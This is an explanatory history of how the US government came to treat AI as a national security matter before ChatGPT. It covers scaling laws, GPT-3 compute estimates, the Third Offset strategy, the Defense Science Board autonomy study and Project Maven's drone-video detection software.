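# How the US Government Came to See AI as a National Security Matter Before ChatGPT, and How Seriously It Took Scaling

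## What did AI, compute and scaling mean in Washington around 2020?

Between 2014 and 2022 the United States government came to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. Officials started with military uses, such as software that finds vehicles and people in drone video. By October 2022 they had moved on to hardware, and that month the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train large AI models. On November 30, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made such models famous.

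So the policy came before the public excitement. It is harder to tell how many officials were acting on the scaling argument, the claim that AI models will keep improving predictably as developers train them with more computing power. On this view, whoever has the most computing power will have the most capable AI. Judging who accepted the argument requires some understanding of how the technology worked around 2020 and what people in Washington were reading about it.

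### Neural networks and training

The Pentagon defined AI broadly, as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence." *Understanding AI Technology* (Allen, 2020), a guide for Pentagon managers with no technical background, points out that this definition covers autopilots, missile guidance and even tax software. In those older systems, programmers write the rules by hand. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, ran on tens of thousands of rules that engineers wrote with the help of grandmasters. The excitement of the 2010s was about machine learning, in which an algorithm works out the rules from examples that people supply.

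Most of the recent progress in machine learning came from neural networks. A neural network is, in effect, a very long arithmetic formula. It takes an image or a stretch of text that has been turned into numbers, applies layers of multiplications and additions, and produces a guess. The adjustable numbers in the formula, called parameters, start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. During training, the developers' software feeds in an example, measures how wrong the guess was, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

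A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people have written. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. Training a network to find trucks in drone video usually requires people to mark the trucks in thousands of images first, which is one reason Pentagon officials worried so much about data.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. When training ends, the parameters stay fixed and the developer can put many copies of the model into use.

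### Compute, and how much of it GPT-3 took

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. They count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Manufacturers rate chips in FLOP per second, while developers measure a training run in total FLOP, and the two are easy to confuse.

The total for a language model is fairly simple to estimate. To process one token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working back through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. That gives a rule of thumb:

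training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts the compute used to train the model at 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). A machine doing a quadrillion operations every second would need about ten years to do that, so OpenAI spread the work over many Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Once trained, the model uses only 2 FLOP per parameter to produce a token, or about 350 billion FLOP, so GPT-3 could write some 900 billion tokens before using as much compute as its training took.

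*AI Chips*, an April 2020 study from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, estimated that running the same AI application on older or general-purpose chips cost tens to thousands of times as much as running it on leading specialized ones.

### The scaling law

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI had released the measurements behind the scaling argument. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported the loss of trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, across the tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

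Kaplan and colleagues found that when developers use their compute C efficiently, the loss L follows a simple curve:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C₀ has no deep meaning, since it depends on details such as how the developers cut text into tokens. The exponent, -0.05, determines how fast loss falls as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, which is a drop of 11 percent. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79, and halving it would take 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million times as much. These figures assume that the developers also enlarge the model and the dataset in the right proportions, which by the 2020 estimates meant a model five times larger and twice as much data for every tenfold increase in compute.

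This is a poor return, but the relation was valuable to companies because it was regular. It held while compute grew a hundred-million-fold, and the exact shape of the network hardly affected it. A developer could therefore estimate the loss of a model costing a hundred times more before paying for it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that scaling laws "de-risk" such investments by turning trial and error into something closer to engineering. GPT-3 was an early test. Brown and colleagues reported that the trend continued through another hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations.

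The law is a curve that researchers fitted to data, without an established theory to explain it. Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail at some point, because human writing is never wholly predictable and the loss therefore cannot fall to zero. Their equations also began to contradict one another at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP), though they warned that this figure could be ten times too high or too low. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Anyone who argued in the summer of 2020 that the trend would hold for much larger models was extrapolating beyond the measurements, into a range where Kaplan and colleagues were unsure that it would.

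### Why a small fall in loss can bring new abilities

Ten times the compute reduces a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next word, by 11 percent, which does not sound like a national security matter. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the right token a probability of about 5 percent. With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 2.67 and the typical probability rises to about 7 percent.

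But the loss is an average over every kind of text, and any one skill accounts for a tiny part of it. Few tokens on the internet depend on doing a sum correctly, so a model could go from getting nearly all of those wrong to getting most of them right with little change in the average. This happened with addition. Ganguli and colleagues point out that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time, while the 13-billion version was right 8 percent of the time and the full model 80 percent. They compare the loss to a seasonal average and a specific ability to the weather on a given day. Gopher, a later model from Google's DeepMind laboratory, showed a similar jump on a broad multiple-choice exam. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent (guessing would give 25), and the full 280-billion version scored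 60.

GPT-3 also picked up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called this behavior surprising and noted that it was mostly absent from GPT-2, a predecessor more than 100 times smaller.

A reader could have used the January 2020 formula to make a good estimate of GPT-3's loss, but not to work out that GPT-3 would be able to add, because the formula contains nothing about addition or any other task. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point about economic growth, where the smooth total does not show which inventions produced it.

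It is debatable how sudden the jumps are. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper on predictability and emergence, raises the possibility that the choice of metric produces some of them. Suppose a sum has a three-digit answer and is marked right only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 12 percent, and one that gets each digit right nine times in ten will score about 73 percent. The underlying skill may have improved gradually between the two. This makes the jumps easier to understand, but it is of limited help to an official trying to plan ahead, who would first have to know which skill to measure.

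### What official Washington read about AI

Very little of this had reached the standard briefing documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), a background report for members of Congress updated that November, classed all existing AI as "Narrow AI," meaning systems for specific problems such as game playing or image recognition. It said experts generally agreed that human-level "General AI" was many decades away. The same sentence appears in the 2019 edition, which came out six months before GPT-3. The 2020 edition uses the heading "Scaling" for a passage about swarms of cheap drones overwhelming an expensive fighter jet.

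In his April 2020 guide for the Pentagon, Allen listed growing computing power among four reasons for AI's recent progress. But he also told managers that nearly all machine learning runs on commodity hardware and that "having enough of the right data tends to be the key." Three months earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had written that "big models may be more important than big data." The two claims may be compatible, since Allen was advising people who wanted to sort drone footage or predict equipment failures, and their bottleneck probably was labeled data. Still, his guide suggests that a well-briefed Pentagon manager would have thought of AI as software that ran on ordinary hardware and depended mainly on having the right data.

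That August, Ben Buchanan's CSET paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* gave compute a more equal place. It explained machine learning to policymakers as the product of data, algorithms and computing power, and used GPT-3 as its example. Briefing papers like this are decent evidence of what was commonly known in Washington, but much weaker evidence of what a few specialists inside the government believed.

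### The offices involved

In April 2017, the Pentagon began Project Maven, a program to apply computer vision to drone video. In 2018 it added a central AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which it folded into a larger data and AI office in 2022. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the intelligence agencies. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018; its task, according to the preface to its *Final Report*, was to make recommendations to the President and Congress. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown in January 2019, supplies the government with analysis from outside it.

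The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House staff that coordinates security policy among departments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. Unlike NSCAI and CSET, which could only advise, BIS could forbid a company to export a chip.

Washington had set up most of this before OpenAI published its scaling law. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, had already listed a White House AI initiative and an interim report from NSCAI among that year's steps.

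| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2014 | Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announces the effort that becomes the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep the US military's technological lead |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* |
| April 2017 | The Pentagon begins Project Maven |
| July 2017 | China publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
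| January 2018 | The US National Defense Strategy names AI as a key technology for future wars |
| June 2018 | The Pentagon establishes the JAIC |
| August 2018 | The defense act for fiscal year 2019 creates NSCAI |
| January 2019 | CSET opens at Georgetown University |
| February 2019 | The White House launches the American AI Initiative |
| November 2019 | NSCAI publishes its interim report |
| January 2020 | OpenAI publishes its scaling law for language models |
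| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 |
| January 2021 | The National AI Initiative Act becomes law as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2021 |
| March 2021 | NSCAI publishes its final report |
| October 7, 2022 | BIS issues the chip rule |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

### Three beliefs that people run together

Saying that officials "took AI seriously" before ChatGPT can mean at least three things: they believed that AI mattered for national security, that models would keep improving as they got larger, or that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be near. A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others.

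By 2020 there was close to a consensus that AI matters for security. In a 2017 study for Harvard's Belfer Center, Taniel Chan and Greg Allen, who later wrote the Pentagon guide, had argued that future progress in AI could rank with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology. In April 2020 Allen wrote that nearly all Defense Department officials saw AI as a trend with significant implications for national security. None of this depends on scaling, because software that sorts satellite images, for example, is useful to an intelligence agency even if it never gets any better.

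The forecast that models would keep improving as they grew larger was much less common, though some specialists held it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, published in February 2021, summarizes a workshop on GPT-3 where several participants were optimistic that the trend would continue for models far larger than GPT-3. An official who agreed had a reason to care who owned the most advanced chips, while one who simply wanted better drone software might reasonably have cared more about data and procurement.

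AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. In October 2020, CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy, gave the computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey* as an example, and stressed that existing AI was not AGI. A scaling law cannot predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what loss, if any, would correspond to it. Someone could expect steady gains from bigger models and still think AGI was many decades away. The Congressional Research Service told Congress that experts thought it was that far off.

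Each of the three beliefs also requires different evidence. A general's speech about AI deciding future wars is good evidence that the general thought AI mattered, but almost no evidence of what the general thought about scaling. To show that an official accepted the scaling argument, a researcher would look for a document, preferably from the time, in which that person discussed model size, training compute or the scaling trend.

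## Why did defense officials decide between 2014 and 2018 that AI would be decisive?

Pentagon leaders' interest in AI grew out of their worry about Chinese and Russian missiles. On November 15, 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel signed a memo launching the Defense Innovation Initiative, and in a speech the same day he said he expected it to become a third "offset" strategy. He put his deputy, Robert Work, in charge. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014) lists the fields where Hagel most wanted breakthroughs, which did not include AI: robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing. In December 2015, Work was telling audiences that AI and autonomy would make the whole strategy possible.

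### The first two offsets

Work used the term "offset strategy" to mean canceling out an opponent's strengths with better technology and new ways of fighting, so that the United States does not have to match the opponent tank for tank. He gives his fullest account of the history in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015), the transcript of a joint appearance with a NATO commander.

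In 1953, President Eisenhower estimated that the United States and its allies would need 92 divisions to have any chance of stopping 175 Soviet ones in Europe. They could not afford that many, so he cut manpower and relied on nuclear weapons, where the United States had a long lead. This strategy, known as the first offset, lost its effectiveness once the Soviet Union had built a comparable arsenal, because the threat to use nuclear weapons was no longer believable.

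The second offset began in 1973 with a Pentagon research program, which recommended conventional weapons that almost never miss. Defense officials then asked the military's research agency, DARPA, to combine several technologies into a system called Assault Breaker. Aircraft would find Soviet tanks far behind the front line, and missiles would scatter anti-armor munitions over them. After a successful demonstration in 1982, the head of the Soviet General Staff concluded that such weapons could do as much damage as tactical nuclear ones. The US military used early versions of this technology against Iraq in 1991, and the results impressed other militaries.

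Historians are more cautious about the offset story. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's Joint History Office, points out that nobody in Eisenhower's time called his policy the First Offset. Because the Warsaw Pact never invaded, nobody can know whether either strategy would have worked in a war. Work told the RAND team that he got the idea from a YouTube video in which Paul Kaminski, who led the development of stealth aircraft, described the two episodes. Stephanie O'Sullivan, formerly the second-ranking official in US intelligence, called the story a useful "myth" that gave people permission to think differently.

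The history was persuasive inside the Pentagon, but it could not tell Work which technology to back next.

### Why the lead seemed to be shrinking

In a December 2015 speech at CNAS, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work said the second offset was wearing out because at least two large states were spending heavily to match American guided weapons. He said the Pentagon had been slow to respond because it had spent 14 years fighting in the Middle East (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, 2015).

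The United States fights most of its wars overseas, so it must first move forces across an ocean. Work's planners worried about an enemy that could fire as many long-range missiles as the United States, just as accurately. American forces would have to break into the region under that fire, then fight an equally well-armed opponent, all under cyberattack and radio jamming. Officials called this the anti-access/area-denial problem. They had an early example from Ukraine, whose commanders told the Pentagon that Russian artillery hit them within minutes after they switched on a radio.

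Work also complained that rivals stole American designs through hacking and went straight to production. The Pentagon also no longer controlled the technologies it wanted. Military laboratories had produced most of the important advances in the 1950s and 1970s, but by 2014 robotics and advanced computing came from companies that sold to anyone. Hagel admitted this when he announced the initiative.

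This last point limited what an offset could achieve. In the 1970s, American planners knew the Soviet Union could not keep up in electronics. Work did not think planners could assume the same about China, and he told the CNAS audience not to count on a lasting advantage. He compared the situation to the 1920s and 1930s, when every major army had access to radios, aircraft and tanks, and the Germans gained an edge by combining them well.

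### How autonomy became the answer

Work had been interested in military robots for years. In January 2014, while running CNAS, he and Shawn Brimley published a report about preparing for war in the "robotic age." The emphasis on AI came later, and a study by the Defense Science Board (2016), a panel of outside experts who advise the Secretary of Defense, seems to have strongly influenced it.

Gentile and colleagues write that this study of autonomy strongly shaped Work's thinking. It probably did so during 2015, not between June and November 2014 as they say, because the Pentagon's acquisition chief only ordered the study in November 2014 and the board finished gathering information in August 2015. The later date would also explain why AI is missing from Hagel's list and from the list of commercial technologies that Work gave in January 2015.

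By December, Work was citing the board directly, saying its members believed that AI and autonomy had reached an inflection point, "even though we are unable to scientifically prove it." He also cited a Bank of America Merrill Lynch forecast that smart machines would perform 45 percent of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10 percent, and a remark by Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, that fully robotic units capable of independent operations might soon exist. Expert judgment, a bank's forecast about factories and a rival general's boast are fairly thin evidence that AI would decide a war.

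Work's concrete examples were better. He described five uses for the technology:

- **Learning systems** would handle jobs too fast for people. Israel's Iron Dome already worked out which incoming rockets would land on empty ground and let them fall. When an American pilot met an unfamiliar radar signal, specialists had to study it after the flight, and DARPA wanted software that would find a countermeasure during the mission.
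- **Human-machine collaboration** would help people make decisions. The F-35 pilot's helmet, for example, combines data from all around the aircraft into one display.
- **Assisted human operations** meant equipment such as wearable electronics for infantry.
- **Combat teaming** paired crewed and uncrewed vehicles, as the Army was doing with its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone.
- **Network-enabled weapons** would keep working under jamming and cyberattack, without GPS if necessary.

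A learning network would connect all five. Work asked his audience to imagine seven missiles fired at a group of ships. One flies high and monitors how the ships defend themselves. If it detects something new, it reports back, a learning machine suggests a response, and a commander approves a change to the software of the next seven missiles. Work admitted that many people in the Pentagon doubted that anyone could perfect such a network or protect it from attack.

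Work insisted throughout that people should make the decisions to kill. Freedberg (2015), reporting on another of his speeches for the trade publication Breaking Defense, described the "centaur" argument behind this policy. In 2005, two amateur chess players using three personal computers had won a tournament against much stronger opposition, and Work thought soldiers and machines could do the same together. He also guessed that authoritarian governments would prefer full automation because they distrust their own people, and that this would give Americans an advantage. His main evidence was that the Soviet Union had planned to automate its strike systems completely.

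Over the next year Work simplified the argument. In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he called the strategy "really kind of simple at its core" and said that advances in AI and autonomy would bring a new era of people and machines fighting together. That September he told an Air Force conference that human-machine networks would let commanders decide faster than ever before, according to *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016). He also assured the audience that the Pentagon was not trying to build Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*.

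The planned spending was more modest than the speeches suggested. Work expected the 2017 budget to include $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test whether the five ideas were sound, and he acknowledged that he was making a bet.

### What the Defense Science Board recommended

The board's June 2016 report defined autonomy as delegating a decision to a system that can choose among courses of action, within set limits, based on its own understanding of the situation. By this definition, a machine that follows fixed rules is automated but not autonomous. The term covers software as well as robots, so a program that plans supply deliveries could qualify.

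The board concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, though it conceded this was hard to quantify. Much of its evidence came from business. Card companies were checking more than 1,200 transactions a second and spotting fraud within 10 milliseconds, and mining companies were running autonomous trucks. Companies were therefore building much of what the Pentagon needed, but the Pentagon's rivals could buy the same products.

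The board recommended that the Pentagon adopt autonomy faster, which meant changing how it bought, tested and secured software. The board also proposed ten trial projects, including undersea vehicles that would clear mines and software to search captured phones and documents while the information was still useful. Finally, it suggested five harder research problems, such as controlling large swarms of cheap machines and giving early warning of social movements abroad. Because budgets were tight, the board recommended no major new programs.

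Much of the report is about trust. Unlike a warehouse robot, a military system faces an enemy who is trying to fool it, and who might even feed a learning system misleading experiences to "mis-train" it. Learning software is also hard to test because its behavior changes as it learns. The board proposed running thousands of simulated cases, checking the most extreme ones in the real world, and continuing to test after the system entered service.

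Pentagon leaders welcomed the study. Inside Defense quoted Frank Kendall, the acquisition chief, calling autonomy critical to keeping a "decisive edge." *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, from the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the board had not examined catastrophic failures in any depth. *Pentagon Plans Autonomous Systems*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that the study made no specific recommendations about fully autonomous weapons for offensive use, the most controversial subject in the field. The same article praised the proposal to automate parts of air planning, where preparing and distributing the daily orders for combat units took 24 hours.

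### Was AI like the atomic bomb?

By 2017 the intelligence agencies were looking beyond particular weapons to how the government should manage a technology as important as AI. The director of IARPA, their research agency, had commissioned Allen and Chan's Belfer Center study of that question. Allen and Chan examined four earlier technologies (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological) and proposed three goals: preserve American technological leadership, support peaceful and commercial use, and reduce the risk of catastrophe.

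Their predictions went well beyond drones. According to The Washington Times (2017), they expected AI to "dramatically augment autonomous weapons and espionage capabilities" and took seriously the more speculative possibility that superintelligent systems could threaten humanity.

The nuclear comparison has weaknesses. Companies were developing AI in the open, and anyone with a copy of a program could run it, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs in secret from materials that are scarce and hard to make. Machine learning also has many more uses than a bomb. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that AI is closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a nuclear device or a battleship. If that is right, being first matters less than it did in 1945, and much of the advantage goes to the country that reorganizes its economy and military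 around the technology.

This is a good objection to the view that AI is a weapon one country can have and others cannot. It is weaker against Allen and Chan, who were comparing policy problems. Aircraft had civilian and military uses from early on, so governments had to encourage the industry while limiting who could buy its most dangerous products. Biology and computer security raised the further problem that small groups could do serious harm. AI resembled each of the four cases in some respects, which is a reason to study all of them and to be suspicious of anyone who compares it only to nuclear weapons.

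### AlphaGo, Beijing and Putin

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, so AlphaGo relied on neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China. On July 20 the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

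American interest in AI began before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol and before China released its AI plan, so neither event caused it. Work had put AI at the center of the Third Offset three months before the match, and his argument had changed little by September 2016. AlphaGo was also an awkward example for him, since it won without a human partner. Work left office on July 14, 2017, six days before China released its plan.

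The two foreign statements probably mattered more outside the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service put both in the opening paragraph of its April 2018 report on AI and national security and kept them there in the 2019 edition. CNAS (2018), published that June, also paired them. A member of Congress who had never heard of the Third Offset now had a simple reason to care about AI, because America's rivals had said they intended to win. China's statement is better evidence of that intention than Putin's, since it was a national plan with a target date and his was a remark to students.

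### The 2018 National Defense Strategy

Jim Mattis, who became defense secretary in January 2017, disliked the Third Offset as a slogan and dropped the name. General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking military officer, recalled Mattis telling him that it was a way of getting new capabilities, not a strategy. Selva said Mattis reduced much of it to getting information to the right people at the right time, an idea Mattis kept.

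The National Defense Strategy that Mattis issued in January 2018 nonetheless adopted most of Work's worldview. "Inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism, is now the primary concern," Mattis wrote, and he warned that the American military advantage had been eroding. The public summary lists AI as one of eight technologies that would win future wars, alongside advanced computing, big data analytics, autonomy, robotics, directed energy, hypersonics and biotechnology. AI had a place in the country's main defense document, but the document's central claim concerned China and Russia. A month later Mattis went further, telling reporters that AI had made him question his belief that the fundamental nature of war does not change.

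Former officials have since given Work much of the credit. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon strategist at the time, told Gentile and colleagues that the strategy could not have existed without the Third Offset. These are the recollections of people who were involved, and the historians say nobody can prove a direct link, though they think Work contributed significantly. His once-marginal vocabulary had certainly entered official policy. Work and others say the White House had refused until the end of the Obama administration to accept language describing China as a potential adversary.

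### Objections to a race

Some of Work's listeners wondered whether the United States was entering a race that nobody could win. At the December 2015 event, Freedberg asked whether the American military had any enduring advantage or would have to keep running just to stay in place. Work would not promise a lasting advantage. He thought the United States was starting with better people, and he did not mind rivals copying its technology so long as the United States moved faster than they did. His answer more or less accepted that the race would have no end.

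Brimley, who was chairing, raised a different complaint, that enthusiasts for new technology forget that war is a human activity. Work agreed that it is, but rejected the complaint. He said that technology had only ever mattered when armies changed how they fought in order to use it, and that the whole purpose of the Third Offset was to make soldiers more effective.

A more basic criticism is that planners were helping to create the rivalry they described. Work told the same audience that he was planning against what Russia and China could do, "not necessarily intentions," and that he wanted competitors to wonder what the Pentagon was hiding. A Chinese planner who followed the same rules would conclude that China had to build more. Gentile and colleagues mention a related argument, that officials called the two countries competitors to justify spending on new technology, but decline to judge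 it. The Pentagon replied by appealing to deterrence, with Work arguing that a visible American lead would make war between great powers less likely. The Defense Science Board had also told him, "We're already in this competition whether we like it or not."

Analysts also disagreed about AI itself. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2018 that a few expected it to have minimal effect on combat, while more expected its effect to be evolutionary or even revolutionary.

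### What the documents say about computing power

When these officials called AI decisive, they generally meant that it would let American forces make decisions faster, operate machines with less supervision and find useful information in more data than people could read. The Defense Science Board stated that none of this required solving "the long-term AI problem of general intelligence." Its members thought that language software would probably be available in the near term, and that general-purpose reasoning and the ability to transfer skills between tasks might come in the long term.

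Model size played no part in this reasoning. In his December 2015 speech, Work named "deep learning systems" as the first of his five building blocks but mentioned computing power only once, as something that was speeding up battlefield networks. Hagel's list included big data but not computing. Mattis's strategy listed "advanced computing" separately from AI and did not connect the two.

The board came closest to the scaling argument but still stopped well short of it. It explained that AI was "benefiting from advances in computational power as well as availability of vast data sets," which was a sound description of the field in 2016. But in its table of what autonomous systems needed, it put high-volume computing under "available today."

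## Why did the Pentagon begin with computer vision, and how did Project Maven work?

Robert Work had spent two years describing networks of learning machines that would help American forces outfight China or Russia. The first program he set up, Project Maven, was much more modest. Its software would look for people and vehicles in drone video from the war against the Islamic State (ISIS), so that analysts would not have to watch all of it.

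For years the public knew Maven mainly from official statements. In 2026 the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson published a considerably less flattering history, *Project Maven: A Marine Colonel, His Team, and the Dawn of AI Warfare*. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that Manson conducted hundreds of interviews but wonders whether some of her military sources gave her a curated view.

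### Why images came first

Image recognition had improved more visibly than any other part of AI. Researchers measured this progress with ImageNet, a yearly contest in which software sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto had the right category among its top five guesses about 85 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the runner-up. By 2015 the best entry scored above 96 percent, compared with about 95 percent for a researcher who had labeled 1,500 of the pictures himself.

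Work later said that the day computers beat people on the ImageNet test was "an important day" for the Defense Department, according to *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets*, a Military.com article. The test was narrow because most ImageNet pictures are ordinary photographs of an obvious subject, whereas a truck filmed from a drone may be a few dozen pixels of roof.

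The Pentagon also had far more video than it could use. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* before he joined the Pentagon, reported that a team working around the clock got through only a fraction of one drone's footage, and that most sensor data disappeared without anyone looking at it. Analysts did the tedious work of counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, told a conference that adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

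Experts from companies and universities had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Analyzing drone video easily met the first two conditions, but it met the other two only as long as the software was used for tasks such as counting cars and did not help choose targets for strikes.

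Results were also easy to check, since anyone can look at a frame and see whether the software has marked a truck. Nobody could run a comparable check on the network of learning missiles Work had imagined without fighting a war.

Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, had the idea for the project. When Work asked for a demonstration, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. Kraus writes that the demonstration impressed Work, who approved the project.

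### The memo and the first team

On April 26, Work signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the team to organize data labeling, obtain algorithms, work out what computing equipment it needed, and build the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The first product would detect objects in drone video, classify them and alert an analyst. The Pentagon's intelligence office would oversee the team, but the team would report directly to Work every month, which probably helped it get past the usual obstacles.

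The team started with six people. According to Allen, none was an expert in AI or even in computer science. Shanahan directed the project and Cukor ran it day to day. Their first task was to bring together companies that could build the software and analysts who would use it.

Normally one Pentagon office writes the requirements for a new system, another develops it and a third puts it into service, which can take many years. Maven's team did all three at the same time. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Cukor said in July 2017, in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

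### How the software learned to find a truck

A detector takes a frame of video and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "vehicle" and a score for how likely the label is to be right. The user chooses a threshold, and the software displays only the boxes that score above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real objects.

Cukor said Maven was concentrating on 38 classes of object that mattered in the fight against ISIS. Government analysts sorted and cleaned the footage, and a commercial company helped them label it. By December 2017 they had labeled more than 150,000 images and hoped to reach 1 million by the end of January. They needed so many because a truck looks different from another height or angle, at lower resolution, or in a crowded street.

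Engineers then trained the network on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Allen wrote that traditional computer systems were "practically useless" for this. The Pentagon had spent billions of dollars moving to the cloud, but that infrastructure wasn't designed for training AI, so Maven built its own clusters. Cukor described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger package of software and hardware. The detector's ability to find trucks came almost entirely from its parameters, which it learned from the labeled frames.

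Maven gave analysts unfinished versions to try, so they could point out problems early. Engineers then retrained the network with more data and sent out a new version. Under contracts the Pentagon signed between September 2018 and February 2020, developers delivered an improved algorithm every six months, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022).

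### The first deployment

In December 2017, about six months after it received the money, the team used its first algorithms on real missions, analyzing video from a small reconnaissance drone called the ScanEagle. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, reported that after a week the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Allen wrote that users were full of praise and called the project's success "frankly incredible."

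Reports at the time mentioned the Middle East and the war against ISIS, but Manson says the first algorithms went to a base in Somalia. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she explained that a failure there would not upset many people and that somebody on the team knew the commander. The special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. The software processed each frame separately, so its marks flickered, and it marked everything it recognized, whether or not it was of interest to anyone.

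Maven then sent a contractor who understood drone analysis and persuaded the operators to try again. They worked through practical details, such as whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, the software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. This won over some skeptics, but more than half of the software's detections were still wrong.

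Manson's account is probably more reliable than Allen's. She spoke to people years later, when they had less reason to defend the project, while Allen wrote within weeks of the deployment. But the performance figures do not necessarily conflict.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a drone films for ten hours at 30 frames per second, and a truck appears once, for ten seconds. Suppose the detector finds the truck in 90 percent of the frames that contain it and raises a false alarm in one of every thousand frames that do not.

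total frames = 10 × 3,600 × 30 = 1,080,000

false alarms ≈ 1,080,000 × 0.001 = 1,080

correct detections = 300 × 0.9 = 270

share of detections that are correct = 270 / (270 + 1,080) = 20 percent

Four out of five frames the detector flags contain no truck, because nearly all of the video is empty and even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. Looking for 38 classes produces more. If each class had the same error rate, the analyst could face about 4,100 false alarms an hour.

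Engineers can tell the software to ignore anything that does not last for several frames. Requiring three detections in a row would remove almost all random errors, but many errors are not random, because a rock that looks like a truck in one frame will usually look like a truck in the next. The example also explains the flicker, since software that misses one frame in ten will drop its mark about three times a second.

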